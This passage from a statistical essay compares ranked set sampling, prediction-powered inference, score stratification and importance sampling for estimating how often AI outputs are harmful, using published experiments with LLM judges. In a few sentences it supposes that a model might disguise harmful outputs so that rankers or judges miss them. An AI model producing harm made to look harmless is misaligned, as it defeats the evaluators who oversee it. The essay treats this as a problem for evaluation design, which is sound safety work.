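variance = λ²Var(s)/N + Var(y − λs)/n.

The first part comes from having scored only N outputs, and the second from having measured only n. PPI originally used a λ of 1, which gives the judge's scores full weight. According to the original paper, this does worse than ignoring the judge when the judge isn't good enough or the pool is too small.

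Suppose the careful scores and the judge's scores have the same variance σ² and a correlation of 0.4, and the pool is very large. With λ = 1, the variance of the difference between them is σ²(1 − 0.8 + 1), or 1.2σ². The estimate therefore has 20% more variance than the plain average, even though the judge's scores carry some information about harm.

Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic added the weight in *PPI++* (2023). A λ of 0 gives the plain average and a λ of 1 gives the original method. The best value for a mean is

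λ = Cov(y, s) / [(1 + n/N) Var(s)],

and with it the variance becomes

(σ²/n) × [1 − ρ²/(1 + n/N)],

where ρ is the correlation between judge score and careful score. This can't exceed σ²/n. In the example above, the best weight is 0.4, and the estimate is 16% less variable than the plain average instead of 20% more.

The formula also shows that the benefit of scoring more outputs levels off. With four scored outputs for each measured one, 1/(1 + n/N) is 0.80, and with a hundred it is 0.99. Divekar used 30 human-labelled searches and found that adding LLM judgments reduced the standard error of a search-quality measure from 4.45 to 3.50, about what 48 labels would give without the judgments. The benefit levelled off there too, with 3,000 scored searches giving almost the same standard error as 60,000.

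Lee and colleagues propose a correction for yes-or-no judgments that has no such weight. They estimate the judge's two error rates from labelled examples, then solve for the true share of positive cases. Their estimate has more variance, but it stays unbiased when the labelled set contains a different share of positives from the population, provided the judge's error rates are the same in both. They calculated that human labels alone would have lower variance for all seven judges they examined on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between two models' answers. On the easier AlpacaEval benchmark, a judge was accurate enough for the corrected estimate to have lower variance than human labels alone. This is harder to achieve when harms are rare. By their formula, if 5% of outputs are harmful and the judge is equally accurate on harmful and harmless outputs, it has to be right about 96% of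 the time for the correction to reduce variance.

### Ranks and scores on equal information

A fair comparison of ranks with scores gives the ranker and the scorer the same proxy. Suppose that the proxy and the careful score are normal variables with correlation ρ, and that the ranker orders each set of five exactly by the proxy. Ranking sets of five perfectly by the careful score would give a delta of 0.64. Ranking by the proxy instead multiplies each stratum mean's distance from the overall mean by ρ, so delta becomes 0.64ρ². In large samples, the variance of the JPS estimate is therefore 1 − 0.64ρ² times that of the plain average.

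Regression can be applied to the same outputs. Sets of five contain four unmeasured outputs for every measured one, so N = 4n and the fraction of variance left is 1 − 0.8ρ². If the judge can score an unlimited pool, the fraction is 1 − ρ². The table gives these fractions, with the relative efficiency in brackets.

| Correlation ρ | JPS, sets of five | Regression, same outputs | Regression, unlimited pool |
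| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 0.94 (1.06) | 0.93 (1.08) | 0.91 (1.10) |
| 0.5 | 0.84 (1.19) | 0.80 (1.25) | 0.75 (1.33) |
| 0.7 | 0.69 (1.46) | 0.61 (1.64) | 0.51 (1.96) |
| 0.9 | 0.48 (2.07) | 0.35 (2.84) | 0.19 (5.26) |

Scores do better than ranks in every row, but the difference is small when the proxy is weak. At a correlation of 0.3, ranks make 100 careful measurements as precise as 106, and unlimited scores make them as precise as 110. At 0.9, the figures are 207 with ranks and 526 with scores. Current judges span most of this range. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, tested five LLM judges on chatbot responses and found correlations with the benchmark's reference scores from 0.31 to 0.87.

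The table doesn't account for the precision each method loses in small samples. Regression loses some because the evaluator has to estimate the slope from the same few measurements. *No Free Lunch* (2025) calculates this loss for PPI++ with a very large pool. If the scores are normally distributed, PPI++ is more precise than the plain average only when the correlation exceeds 1/√(n − 2), which is 0.35 with ten measurements and 0.10 with a hundred.

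JPS instead loses precision to uneven and empty strata, and it loses more. If we put 0.64ρ² into Dastbaravarde and colleagues' exact formula for sets of five, the correlation has to reach about 0.68 with ten measurements, and 0.25 with a hundred, before JPS beats the plain mean. The isotonic estimator would lower these thresholds, but ranks have no general advantage when measurements are scarce.

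Ranks still have one technical advantage, which is that the basic JPS mean is exactly unbiased at every sample size. Fitting λ on the same measurements used in the estimate can introduce some bias, but an evaluator can avoid this by fixing λ beforehand, for instance from an earlier evaluation.

### What a rank becomes in a very large set

Both approaches lead to nearly the same procedure once the sets are large. Suppose that an output looks worse than a share u of the pool. Each of the H − 1 comparison outputs looks milder than it with probability u. The fraction of them that do is therefore u on average, with a standard deviation of

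√[u(1 − u)/(H − 1)].

For an output in the middle of the pool, this standard deviation is 0.25 with sets of five, 0.05 with sets of 101 and 0.016 with sets of 1,001. The rank is a noisy estimate of the output's percentile in a small set, but the noise almost disappears when the set is very large.

With sets of 1,001, there would be far more ranks than measured outputs, so the evaluator would have to merge neighbouring ranks, perhaps into ten groups that each cover a tenth of the pool. Score stratification produces the same groups directly. The judge scores every output, and the evaluator sorts the pool by score, cuts it into ten equal parts, and draws a random sample from each part for careful measurement. The one difference is that the evaluator fixes each group's proportional share of the measurements in advance, as in RSS, and this matters less as the sample grows.

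Score stratification is therefore close to the limiting case of JPS. Experiments on it come closest to testing JPS on AI outputs, and they show roughly the most that ranking by the same judge could achieve.

For normal variables, unlimited regression removes a share ρ² of the variance, and the next table shows how much of that reduction the evaluator gets from a rank or a score group.

| What the evaluator knows about each measured output | Part of ρ² removed |
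| --- | --- |
| Its rank among 5 | 0.64 |
| Its rank among 10 | 0.79 |
| Which half of the pool it is in | 0.64 |
| Which fifth of the pool it is in | 0.90 |
| Which tenth of the pool it is in | 0.96 |

Knowing an output's rank among five reduces the variance of the estimate about as much as knowing which half of the pool it belongs to. Dividing the pool into ten groups by automatic score achieves nearly all the reduction that regression could, without fitting a slope.

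### Stratifying and correcting together

An evaluator can also use the scores both to form the groups and to correct the estimate within each one. *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* (Fisch, Maynez and colleagues, 2024) develops this method. The evaluator divides the pool into groups, computes a separate PPI estimate in each, and averages the estimates, weighted by group size. Each group has its own λ, so the evaluator can rely on the judge where it is accurate and largely ignore it elsewhere. For example, a judge may be good at recognising correct answers but poor at recognising wrong ones.

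Fisch and colleagues prove that when estimating a mean, with proportional samples and the same λ in every group, stratifying never increases the large-sample variance of PPI. It leaves the variance unchanged only if every group has the same mean outcome and the same mean judge score.

The tests of stratified PPI used ten groups based on the judge's scores. One dataset, Seahorse, has human ratings of whether 2,727 machine-written summaries were faithful to their source documents. With 300 ratings, more of them taken from groups where the judge seemed unsure, stratified PPI gave about as narrow a confidence interval as 600 ratings would have given without the judge. On a question-answering dataset, PPI++ gave intervals up to 20% narrower than human ratings alone, and stratified PPI gave intervals up to 30% narrower.

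These comparisons show that the combined method works, but not how much each part contributes. If forming the groups already captures most of the useful information in the scores, the correction is an unnecessary complication.

### How much scores helped in practice

Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, tested the package's components separately. They used datasets in which people had already labelled every item, so the true average was known. They hid the labels, let each method reveal up to a quarter of them, and compared its estimate with the true average.

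Three of the datasets, AlpacaFarm, Chatbot Arena and HelpSteer3, record which of two responses people preferred. For each pair, two LLM judges, a Mistral model with 24 billion parameters and a Qwen model with 27 billion, estimated the probability that people would prefer a particular response. The judges scored every pair in both orders, and the researchers averaged the results to cancel any bias towards the first response. The fourth dataset, AttributedQA, contains 1,000 answers from each of 19 question-answering systems. People had marked whether the cited evidence supported each answer, and AutoAIS, an existing automatic checker, supplied the scores.

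The simple reference method used ten score groups, drew a proportional random sample from each, and took a weighted average of the human labels. The next table compares it with two alternatives. One samples without score groups, and the other keeps the groups but adds the best possible linear correction. The slopes for that correction were calculated from all the hidden labels, which a real evaluator wouldn't have. In the table, "error" means mean squared error.

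| Dataset | Labels used | Judge | Error without score groups (reference = 1) | Further reduction from the best linear correction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlpacaFarm | 162 of 648 | Mistral | 1.23 | 1.3% |
| AlpacaFarm | 162 of 648 | Qwen | 1.40 | 3.5% |
| Chatbot Arena | 717 of 2,870 | Mistral | 1.07 | 1.0% |
| Chatbot Arena | 717 of 2,870 | Qwen | 1.16 | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer3 | 504 of 2,017 | Mistral | 1.42 | 3.3% |
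| HelpSteer3 | 504 of 2,017 | Qwen | 1.62 | 1.5% |
| AttributedQA, 19 systems | 250 of 1,000 each | AutoAIS | up to 2.96 | 1.5% to 5.3% |

Score groups reduced the error in every case, but by very different amounts. Sampling without them increased the error by only 7% on Chatbot Arena with the Mistral judge, but almost tripled it for one of the question-answering systems.

To check that the gain came from the judges' information, Liu and colleagues shuffled the scores at random among the items in one test and gave every item the same score in another. They repeated each test 100 times for every dataset and judge. The average error with ten groups stayed within 0.2% of the error without groups. Useless scores didn't help or do any noticeable harm, as theory also predicts for useless ranks in a large sample.

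With ten groups, the correction reduced the remaining variance by only 1.0% to 5.3%. This fits the table for normal variables well, although none of the human labels were normal. In that table, ten groups leave 1 − 0.96ρ² of the variance and perfect regression leaves 1 − ρ², so the correction can reduce the remaining variance by at most 1.3% at a correlation of 0.5 and 3.8% at 0.7.

When Liu and colleagues dropped the score groups, a simple linear calibration reduced the error on the preference data by between 5% and 38%, about as much as the groups had. With ten groups, the same calibration changed the error by less than 1%. Using the scores once, either to form groups or to calibrate, therefore gave nearly all the benefit.

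On the preference data, correcting with a separate slope in each of the ten groups made the error 3% to 9% larger than with no correction. With labels for only 5% of the items, it made the error 1.3 to 2.1 times as large. Liu and colleagues therefore recommend starting with five to ten score groups, proportional samples and a plain weighted average. They also tried taking unequal numbers of labels from the groups, and the results ranged from large gains to large losses.

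Their small-budget experiments allow a rough estimate of what JPS might have achieved, because a rank among five is about as informative as knowing which half of the pool an output is in. With labels for 5% of the items, two score groups gave relative efficiencies of 1.05 to 1.43 on the preference data, and ten groups gave 1.07 to 1.56. Ranking sets of five with the same judges should give efficiencies near the two-group figures, or a little lower because the rank strata would be uneven.

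The stand-in works badly if quality changes abruptly at one point in the ordering. If every output in the upper half of the pool were good and every output in the lower half were bad, two score groups would remove all the variance, while ranks among five would remove only 51% of it. The estimate also provides little evidence about rare harm, because the human labels recorded preferences and supported answers, neither of which is rare.

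### When ranks could still be better

The comparison so far has assumed that the ranks and scores are based on the same proxy. A supporter of JPS can answer that people are often better at comparing than at scoring. A reviewer may not know whether a transcript deserves a 4 or a 6, or may grow more lenient over an afternoon, but still see immediately which of five transcripts is the worst.

According to the formulas, for normal variables and sets of five, ranking matches regression on the same outputs if the impressions behind the ranks correlate with careful measurement about 1.12 times as strongly as the scores do. To match a judge that scores an unlimited pool, the ratio has to be 1.25. So a human ranker whose impressions have a correlation of 0.63 with the careful scores would do as well as an LLM judge with a correlation of 0.5 that scores the entire log. That is not a demanding requirement,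 particularly for harms that the judge tends to miss.

Related evidence comes from Landesberg, who had GPT-5 judge responses on a scale from 0 to 100 and found that it used only about 20 different values. When two responses to the same prompt came from similar models, they received identical scores 67% of the time. Landesberg then showed the judge 7,000 pairs of responses and asked which response in each was better. Ties fell from 59.8% to 3.9%, even though the judge could still declare a tie. The judge's improvement over random choice rose from 21% to 61% of the improvement that perfect choices would bring. On pairs with tied scores but different reference labels, the judge nearly always picked a side and was right 78.5% of the time, so direct comparison recovered information that the scores had missed.

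This is weaker evidence for ranks than it first appears, because Landesberg studied how to choose the best response to a single prompt. JPS compares outputs drawn at random, which usually answer different prompts. Differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variance in the judge's scores, so ties should be less common in a JPS set. Ties also do less harm when the aim is to estimate a mean. A score with only two values, each given to half of the outputs, would tie on half of all pairs, yet for normal variables it would improve the estimate as much as a rank among five.

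Comparisons don't always help. In a stricter test with four responses per prompt, Landesberg had judges compare every pair. GPT-4.1-mini achieved 12% of the possible improvement with comparisons and 26% with ordinary scores, while GPT-5 achieved 69% with comparisons and 80% with scores. These tests were small, on 100 and 40 prompts, but ranking a set of five is more like this task than like a single comparison. Pairwise prompts can also amplify a judge's biases, which someone could exploit to game the ranking.

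There are simpler ways to fix coarse scores than replacing them with ranks. Liu and colleagues derived the Mistral judge's scores from the probabilities it assigned to each possible verdict, which gives a continuous scale. Landesberg scored each response five times and averaged the results, which reduced the share of prompts with a tie for the top score from 99% to 29%.

If an LLM judge can score the whole log, there is little reason to have it rank small sets instead. The argument for ranks is stronger with human reviewers, who can't read 10,000 transcripts and may not score consistently over 500. But all of Landesberg's rankers were LLMs, so the claim that people rank AI outputs more reliably than they score them still needs a direct test. An evaluator could test it cheaply by having the same reviewers score some outputs and rank others, then checking both against careful measurements.

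## The case for measuring the most suspicious outputs

JPS and proportional score stratification both send a cross-section of the model's outputs to the expert. If 1% of outputs are harmful, a cross-section of 200 contains two harmful ones on average and none 13% of the time. Evaluators who care mainly about rare harms would rather have the ranker or judge pick out suspicious outputs and use most of the careful measurements on those. They would then weight the results so that the estimate still describes the whole population.

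### Why ranks barely help with rare harms

Suppose the expert's verdict is yes or no, a share p of outputs are harmful, and the ranker makes no mistakes. A set of H outputs contains a harmful one with probability 1 − (1 − p)^H, which is about Hp when p is small. Sets with two harmful outputs are very rare. The top rank stratum therefore has a harm rate of about Hp, and the other strata have a rate of about 0. The variance of the verdicts is p(1 − p), or roughly p, so

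delta ≈ [(Hp − p)² + (H − 1)p²] / (Hp) = (H − 1)p.

With sets of five and a prevalence of 1%, delta is about 0.04 and the efficiency is 1.04, compared with the earlier figure of 1.88 for a prevalence of 30%. Ranking helps so little when harms are rare because most sets contain no harmful output. At 1% prevalence, 95% of the outputs in even a perfect ranker's top stratum are harmless.

Larger sets help, but only if there are enough measurements to fill the strata. At 1% prevalence, sets of 100 have an efficiency of 1.9 in very large samples. The efficiency falls to about 1.7 with 1,000 measurements, 1.3 with 300 and 1.1 with 100, according to Dastbaravarde and colleagues' formula. With 300 measurements, the ranker would also have to read 30,000 outputs.

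Scores have the same problem if the evaluator samples proportionally. Even if an LLM judge placed every harmful output in the top tenth of the log, proportional sampling from ten score groups would have an efficiency of only 1.10. 90% of the measurements would still go to groups with no harmful outputs.

### Measuring mostly top-ranked outputs

In unbalanced RSS, the evaluator decides in advance how many measurements each rank gets, instead of giving every rank the same number. Each rank still makes up 1/H of the population, so the estimate is again the plain average of the H stratum means.

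For example, an evaluator might make 200 measurements with sets of five, 180 of them on top-ranked outputs and five on each of the other four ranks. If nine of the 180 are harmful and none of the others are, the estimated prevalence is (0 + 0 + 0 + 0 + 5%)/5, or 1%. The raw share of measured outputs that are harmful, nine out of 200, would be 4.5%.

The best allocation follows from the variance of the estimate, which is (v₁/n₁ + … + v_H/n_H)/H². An extra measurement in stratum r reduces this by an amount roughly proportional to v_r/n_r². If that quantity were larger in one stratum than in another, moving a measurement there would help, so at the optimum it must be equal in all of them. Each n_r should therefore be proportional to √v_r, the standard deviation of the stratum. Survey statisticians call this Neyman allocation. With it, the variance becomes

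(√v₁ + … + √v_H)² / (H²n).

Chen, Stasny and Wolfe applied this to yes-or-no properties in *Unbalanced Ranked Set Sampling for Estimating a Population Proportion* (2006). Under perfect ranking, an output of rank r is harmful when its set contains at least H − r + 1 harmful outputs. The probability of this is the stratum's harm rate, p_r, and the variance within the stratum, v_r, is p_r(1 − p_r). At 1% prevalence and H = 5, the standard deviations of the top three strata are 0.216, 0.031 and 0.003, and the other two are close to zero. The resulting variance is 0.0025/n, compared with 0.0099/n for a simple random sample, so the efficiency is 3.9.

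The next table gives large-sample efficiencies for sets of five with perfect ranking.

| Prevalence | Efficiency with equal numbers per rank | Best share for the top rank | Efficiency with the best allocation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 1.88 | 26% | 2.4 |
| 10% | 1.38 | 56% | 2.9 |
| 3% | 1.12 | 76% | 3.5 |
| 1% | 1.04 | 86% | 3.9 |
| 0.1% | 1.004 | 96% | 4.6 |

As harm becomes rarer, the benefit of equal sampling disappears, while the efficiency of the best allocation rises towards H, the set size. The best allocation also helps when estimating mean harm scores. In the invented population where 70% of outputs score 0 and 3% score 9, perfect ranking in sets of five had an efficiency of 1.46. Giving 61% of the measurements to the top rank and dividing the rest optimally among the other ranks raises it to 3.2.

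This approach also finds more harmful outputs. At 1% prevalence, 200 measurements under the best allocation would find about eight instead of two. A developer who wants to fix the problem needs those examples as well as the estimate.

### What happens if the ranker is wrong

Unlike JPS, this approach can greatly increase the variance if the ranker is poor. Suppose again that 1% of outputs are harmful and that the evaluator gives 90% of the measurements to the top rank and 2.5% to each of the other four. If the ranker is right, the variance is 2.7 times smaller than with simple random sampling. If the ranker consistently puts harmful outputs at the bottom, perhaps because the model disguises them well, the variance is 7.7 times as large. If the ranker guesses, it is 6.4 times as large.

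The estimate stays unbiased in all three cases, so it would average out to the true prevalence of 1% over many evaluations, but a single evaluation can be far off. With 200 measurements and the reversed ranker, only five of the measured outputs come from the bottom rank, where nearly all the harm is. About 77% of such samples contain no harmful output. The evaluator would then report a prevalence of 0%, and the usual formula would give a standard error of zero. In the other samples, each harmful output from the bottom rank adds four percentage points, so the estimate is at least four times the true prevalence.

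A less extreme allocation gives much better protection. The next table shows the variance relative to simple random sampling for sets of five and a prevalence of 1%, with the measurements outside the top rank divided equally among the other four ranks. Values below 1 are gains.

| Share given to the top rank | Perfect ranker | Guessing ranker | Reversed ranker |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% (balanced RSS) | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
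| 50% | 0.41 | 1.36 | 1.54 |
| 60% | 0.35 | 1.67 | 1.92 |
| 90% | 0.37 | 6.44 | 7.69 |

In every column, including the one for a perfect ranker, giving 60% of the measurements to the top rank is better than giving it 90%. The 90% split leaves too few measurements for the fourth rank, which contains a harmful output whenever a set has two.

If every rank gets at least a fraction f of an equal share of the measurements, the variance is at most 1/f times that of a simple random sample, however bad the ranker. This is because each term v_r/n_r is at most 1/f times its value under balanced RSS, which is never less precise than simple random sampling. With sets of five, an equal share is 20%. The 60% split gives each of the other ranks 10%, or half an equal share, so the variance can at most double.

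An evaluator can get roughly the 60% split by making half the measurements on a simple random sample, ranked as in JPS, and the other half on top-ranked outputs from fresh sets. The first half would still be usable as a simple random sample, as in JPS.

Kohlschmidt, Stasny and Wolfe (2012), in *Ranked Set Sampling for a Population Proportion*, tested unbalanced RSS on data from a US household survey. They used 200 measurements to estimate the share of women who were employed, which was 54%. They started from the allocation that would be best under perfect ranking, then moved measurements between ranks, simulating each allocation 10,000 times. Ranking the women by hours worked in the previous week, which had a correlation of 0.76 with employment, improved the estimate considerably even when the allocation was some way from optimal. Ranking by age, which had a correlation of 0.24, helped only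 when the allocation was nearly optimal.

The third ranking variable was whether a woman's family had received public assistance when she was a child. Its correlation with working was only 0.04, and unbalanced RSS did worse than both balanced RSS and simple random sampling at every set size. The loss must have been small, because the allocation for sets of three was 63, 86 and 51, which increases the variance by only about 5% if the ranker is guessing. The best allocation is much more uneven for rarer properties. At a prevalence of 10%, it is 5%, 26% and 69%, which would make the variance 2.8 times as large if the ranker were guessing.

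*generalRSS* gives a condition under which unbalanced RSS is at least as efficient as balanced RSS. Each rank must get at least as many measurements as the rank below it, and the ratio of the two counts must not exceed the ratio of the two strata's variances. If the ranker is guessing, all strata have the same variance, so only equal counts satisfy the condition. An evaluator can't check the condition without knowing how good the ranker is, but a minimum quota works however good or bad the ranker is.

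The confidence interval can also be wrong when the ranking is poor. For proportions, the package assumes perfect ranking when it calculates each stratum's harm rate from the overall estimate. With the 90% split and a reversed ranker, the standard error would be about 4.6 times too small, even if the overall estimate happened to be correct.

### Letting the judge's confidence set the quotas

If an LLM judge scores the whole log, an evaluator can group outputs by score and use Neyman allocation, which makes each group's quota proportional to its size times the standard deviation of its careful measurements. That standard deviation is unknown before measurement, so Fisch and colleagues proposed estimating it from the judge's confidence. If the judge gives every answer in a group a 99% chance of being correct, people are expected to label nearly all of them the same way, so the group gets few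 labels. The confidence intervals remain valid in large samples even if the judge's confidence is badly off, but they can become wider.

Liu and colleagues tested a version of this rule on the 19 AttributedQA systems. They changed only the quotas, keeping the same ten score groups, 250 labels per system and estimator. Compared with proportional quotas, quotas based on the judge's confidence reduced the mean squared error for 13 systems and increased it for six, with changes ranging from a 49.5% reduction to a 71.7% increase. On the preference datasets, the changes ranged from a 7% reduction to a 4% increase.

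The largest gain came from a system where people gave every answer in the lowest five score groups the same verdict. The rule moved labels from those groups, where they were wasted, to groups where verdicts varied. The largest loss came from a system where the judge was almost certain that the cited evidence supported every answer in the top group, but people agreed for only 77% of them. The rule cut that group from 25 labels to five, although people's verdicts there varied a great deal. When Liu and colleagues reduced the budget for this system to 100 labels, the 95% confidence interval contained the true value only 85.5% of the time.

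They then changed the judge's confidence. Making it more extreme, so that a probability of 0.80 became 0.94, increased the error in 26 of 27 tests, while making it milder, so that 0.80 became 0.67, reduced the error in 20. Most of these judges were therefore too confident to set quotas well, and their quotas improved when moved closer to proportional.

Overconfidence would do more damage when harms are rare, because the outputs that the judge considers safe make up nearly the whole log. Suppose that 1% of outputs are harmful and the judge flags 2% of the log. If the flagged outputs include all the harmful ones, half of the flagged outputs are harmful, and measuring only the flagged outputs gives an efficiency of 99. If the judge instead misses one harmful output in ten, even the best allocation has an efficiency of only 5.8, and it puts 76% of the measurements on unflagged outputs. An evaluator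 who trusted the judge and put 90% of the measurements on flagged outputs would do no better than a simple random sample.

More generally, if the judge misses a share m of the harmful outputs, those outputs are scattered through almost the entire log. A simple random sample of n outputs estimates the prevalence of harmful outputs, p, with a variance of about p/n. Estimating the prevalence of the missed ones alone has a variance of about mp/n, even if all n measurements go to outputs the judge didn't flag as suspicious. Concentrating on suspicious outputs therefore can't be much more than 1/m times as efficient as simple random sampling.

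### Learning the quotas from a pilot

An evaluator who doesn't trust the judge's confidence can use part of the budget on a pilot to find out where careful measurements vary. Liu and colleagues took a fifth of the labels proportionally from all groups, then allocated the rest by various rules. With 250 labels and ten groups, the pilot gave each group about five labels.

The proportional fifth was useful even when its results were ignored in setting the remaining quotas, which were based only on the judge's confidence. It had, in effect, set a minimum quota for each group. When the final estimate used all the labels, the error was lower than with proportional sampling for 17 of 19 systems, up from 13. The largest increase in error fell from 72% to 25%, while the largest reduction stayed at about half.

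Quotas based on how much the pilot's human verdicts differed from the judge's scores did worse than quotas based on the judge's confidence for all 19 systems, because five labels are too few to estimate a group's variability well. Averaging the two sets of quotas did better than using the judge's confidence alone for 17 systems, with a median error reduction of 7%. But the averaged quotas' 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 88% to 94% of the time, and on the preference data averaging helped in only one of eight tests.

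The trouble arises partly because the pilot's results affect their own weight in the final average. If a pilot happens to find no harm in a group, the rule assigns that group few further labels, so the misleading pilot results dominate its average, whereas further labels dilute any harm the pilot happens to find. The estimate can therefore be biased, by up to 1.8 percentage points in these experiments, which would be serious for a harm with a prevalence of 1%.

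Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025), in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, address the danger of overconfidence directly. Their method assigns each item its own probability of selection, which is higher where the predictive model seems uncertain, and divides each selected item's prediction error by that probability to keep the estimate unbiased. The variance becomes very large if an item with a large error had a small chance of selection. They therefore mix the two sampling rules:

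selection probability = (1 − ρ) × uncertainty-based probability + ρ × equal probability.

Here ρ is a number between 0 and 1, chosen to minimise the estimated variance. Because that variance estimate may be wrong, ρ can instead be chosen for the worst case within a certain range, which usually moves it closer to 1. Li and colleagues prove that with the best ρ, the final estimate is at least as precise in large samples as under either rule alone. This guarantee requires a good estimate of where the model makes its errors. In a test on post-election survey data with a deliberately weak model, uncertainty-based sampling did worse than equal sampling, and the mixture did better than both.

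In Liu and colleagues' experiments, an adapted version of the mixture had a lower error than its own equal-probability control for 18 of 19 systems, but it did better than proportional sampling from ten score groups for only four. It also exceeded the planned number of labels in about 48% of runs, because it controls that number only on average.

None of these datasets involved rare outcomes. At 1% prevalence, a pilot of 50 measurements has about a 60% chance of containing no harmful outputs, in which case it can't show which groups contain harm that the judge missed. A fixed minimum quota seems safer for rare harms because it doesn't require the evaluator to learn anything first.

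### Importance sampling from a log

Importance sampling selects items with unequal probabilities and corrects for this by weighting each item in inverse proportion to its chance of selection. An output with ten times the usual chance of selection counts one tenth as much in the estimate. Unbalanced RSS follows the same principle, but has only H different weights.

*Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (Marsigli and Lopez de Haro, 2026) combines this with stratification. The method divides the log into groups, gives each group its proportional share of the measurements, and favours suspicious items only within groups. Even a group that looks safe therefore keeps its full share. The paper tests the method by estimating classifiers' error rates, usually with the classifier's own scores as the guide. The table gives relative efficiencies for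 some of these tests.

| Dataset | Error rate | Measurements | Stratified only | Importance sampling only | Combined |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Company data | 0.4% | 500 | 2.57 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 1.0% | 100 | 0.95 | 7.84 | 8.97 |
| Breast cancer | 2.5% | 50 | 1.24 | 0.92 | 1.65 |
| Smaller digits dataset | 3.8% | 80 | not given | 3.44 | 2.20 |
| Credit default | 18.9% | 500 | 1.11 | 1.02 | 1.42 |

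The largest gains came from the two datasets with the rarest errors, as expected from the argument for unequal sampling. On the breast cancer data, importance sampling alone was worse than simple random sampling, but adding groups made it better. The combination isn't always best, though. On the smaller digits dataset, it lost much of the gain because proportional quotas prevented it from moving measurements to the groups with the most errors. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro also show that it can fail if the scores predict the errors very poorly.

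An efficiency of 9 at a 1% error rate is encouraging, but a classifier's uncertainty about its own answer is a natural predictor of its mistakes. A judge's impression of harm may predict actual harm less well, particularly if the model under evaluation produces harmful outputs that look harmless. The strength of the preference for suspicious items also varied between the tests in the table, and an evaluator would have to choose that strength before seeing any measurements.

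### Generating more harmful outputs

All the methods so far select from existing outputs. If a model responds harmfully to a certain prompt once in 10,000 times, a set of 500 responses has only about a 5% chance of including a harmful one, and ranking can't help if the set has none. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) instead sample from an altered version of the model that produces harmful responses more often.

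They make the altered model by steering, which means adding a fixed vector to the model's internal activations. The vector is the difference between the average activations on unsafe and safe examples. For each response x from the steered model, they calculate

weight = (probability of x under the original model) / (probability of x under the steered model).

The estimated risk is the sum of the weights of the harmful responses, divided by the number of responses sampled. Suppose steering raises the chance of a harmful response from 0.01% to 10%, and each harmful response gets a weight of 1/1,000. Among 500 responses, about 50 will be harmful, and the estimate is 50 × 0.001/500, or 0.01%. In practice the weights vary widely, and a few large ones can dominate the estimate.

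Angell and colleagues limit this by keeping the steered model close to the original. They mix the two models' probabilities for each next token, and can switch back to the original model after the first few tokens. They use about a tenth of the prompts to choose how strongly to steer, in what proportions to mix the probabilities, and when to switch back.

They tested five small safety-trained models on 313 harmful requests, with a specialised LLM judge deciding whether each response was harmful. Llama-3.1-8B responded harmfully to 1.6% of the requests when it gave only its most likely response, but 74% of the requests got at least one harmful response when it answered each one 10,000 times. Importance sampling gave estimates that mostly matched the benchmark of 10,000 ordinary samples, with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples.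 It also worked for sycophancy and hallucination in response to ordinary questions, and helped most where the behaviour was rarest.

This is a much larger saving than ranking could offer for such rare events, but the method estimates the risk for only one prompt at a time, and that risk can depend heavily on the wording. Rewording one request raised Llama-3.1-8B's estimated risk from about 1 in 8 million to 28%. To estimate how often harm occurs in use, an evaluator would still need a representative sample of users' prompts. The method also requires access to the model's weights, which an outside auditor may not have.

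The method also relies on an LLM judge to decide which responses count as harmful, and it doesn't correct the judge's errors. The estimate is unbiased for the rate at which the *judge* would call responses harmful. If the judge misses a subtle kind of harm, more samples won't reveal it. An expert could replace the judge, but would then have to assess hundreds of responses for each prompt.

Steering can also miss subtle harm. If the unsafe examples contain only obvious harm, the steered model may produce subtle harm no more often than the original model does, or even less often. A subtly harmful response would then be rare in the sample and could carry a large weight, as a harmful output does when it appears in a rank the evaluator hardly measured.

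## The case for buying more careful measurements instead

Most of the comparisons so far have held the number of careful measurements fixed and ignored the cost of the cheap judgments. Sceptics compare the methods at equal total cost. They argue that the money spent on ranking outputs could pay an expert to measure more of them, and that a larger simple random sample is easier to run, check and defend.

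### The break-even cost

Suppose that one careful measurement costs c_m and that ranking one set costs c_r, including the cost of generating or retrieving the comparison outputs. A budget of B buys B/c_m measurements in a plain random sample, or B/(c_m + c_r) measurements with ranks. In large samples the variances are

plain average: σ²c_m/B

JPS mean: (1 − delta)σ²(c_m + c_r)/B.

JPS has the lower variance if

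c_r/c_m < delta/(1 − delta).

The right-hand side is the relative efficiency minus 1. If ranks make each measurement worth 1.19 plain ones, ranking a set can cost at most 19% as much as a measurement without being worse than buying more measurements.

The next table gives break-even costs for normal variables, as a share of the cost of one careful measurement. The last column assumes the cost of ranking is proportional to the number of outputs the ranker reads, and uses the most favourable set size.

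| Correlation between proxy and careful score | Ranking a set of five | Reading one output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 6% | 1.5% |
| 0.5 | 19% | 4.5% |
| 0.7 | 46% | 10% |
| 0.9 | 107% | 22% |

At a correlation of 0.5, JPS can't save time at any set size if reading an output takes more than 4.5% as long as measuring it. For a three-hour measurement, that limit is about eight minutes.

### Human readers and LLM judges

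A budget of 300 hours covers 100 careful measurements of three hours each. If a reviewer, paid at the same rate as the expert, needs ten minutes to read each long transcript, ranking a set of five takes 50 minutes, or 28% of the time for a measurement. The budget then covers 78 ranked measurements. By the large-sample formula, those 78 are worth 93 plain measurements at a correlation of 0.5 and 114 at 0.7. The small-sample penalty lowers these figures to about 88 and 108, so at a correlation of 0.5 the evaluator would do better to skip the ranking.

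The method suits text less well than pasture. McIntyre's ranker could compare plots at a glance, but a reviewer has to read transcripts to compare them, and reading may be much of the work of measuring them. If an expert needs ten minutes to read a transcript and ten more to settle on a score, ranking five transcripts takes two and a half times as long as measuring one. With normal scores and sets of five, even a perfect ranker saves time only if ranking a set takes less than 177% of the time needed for one measurement.

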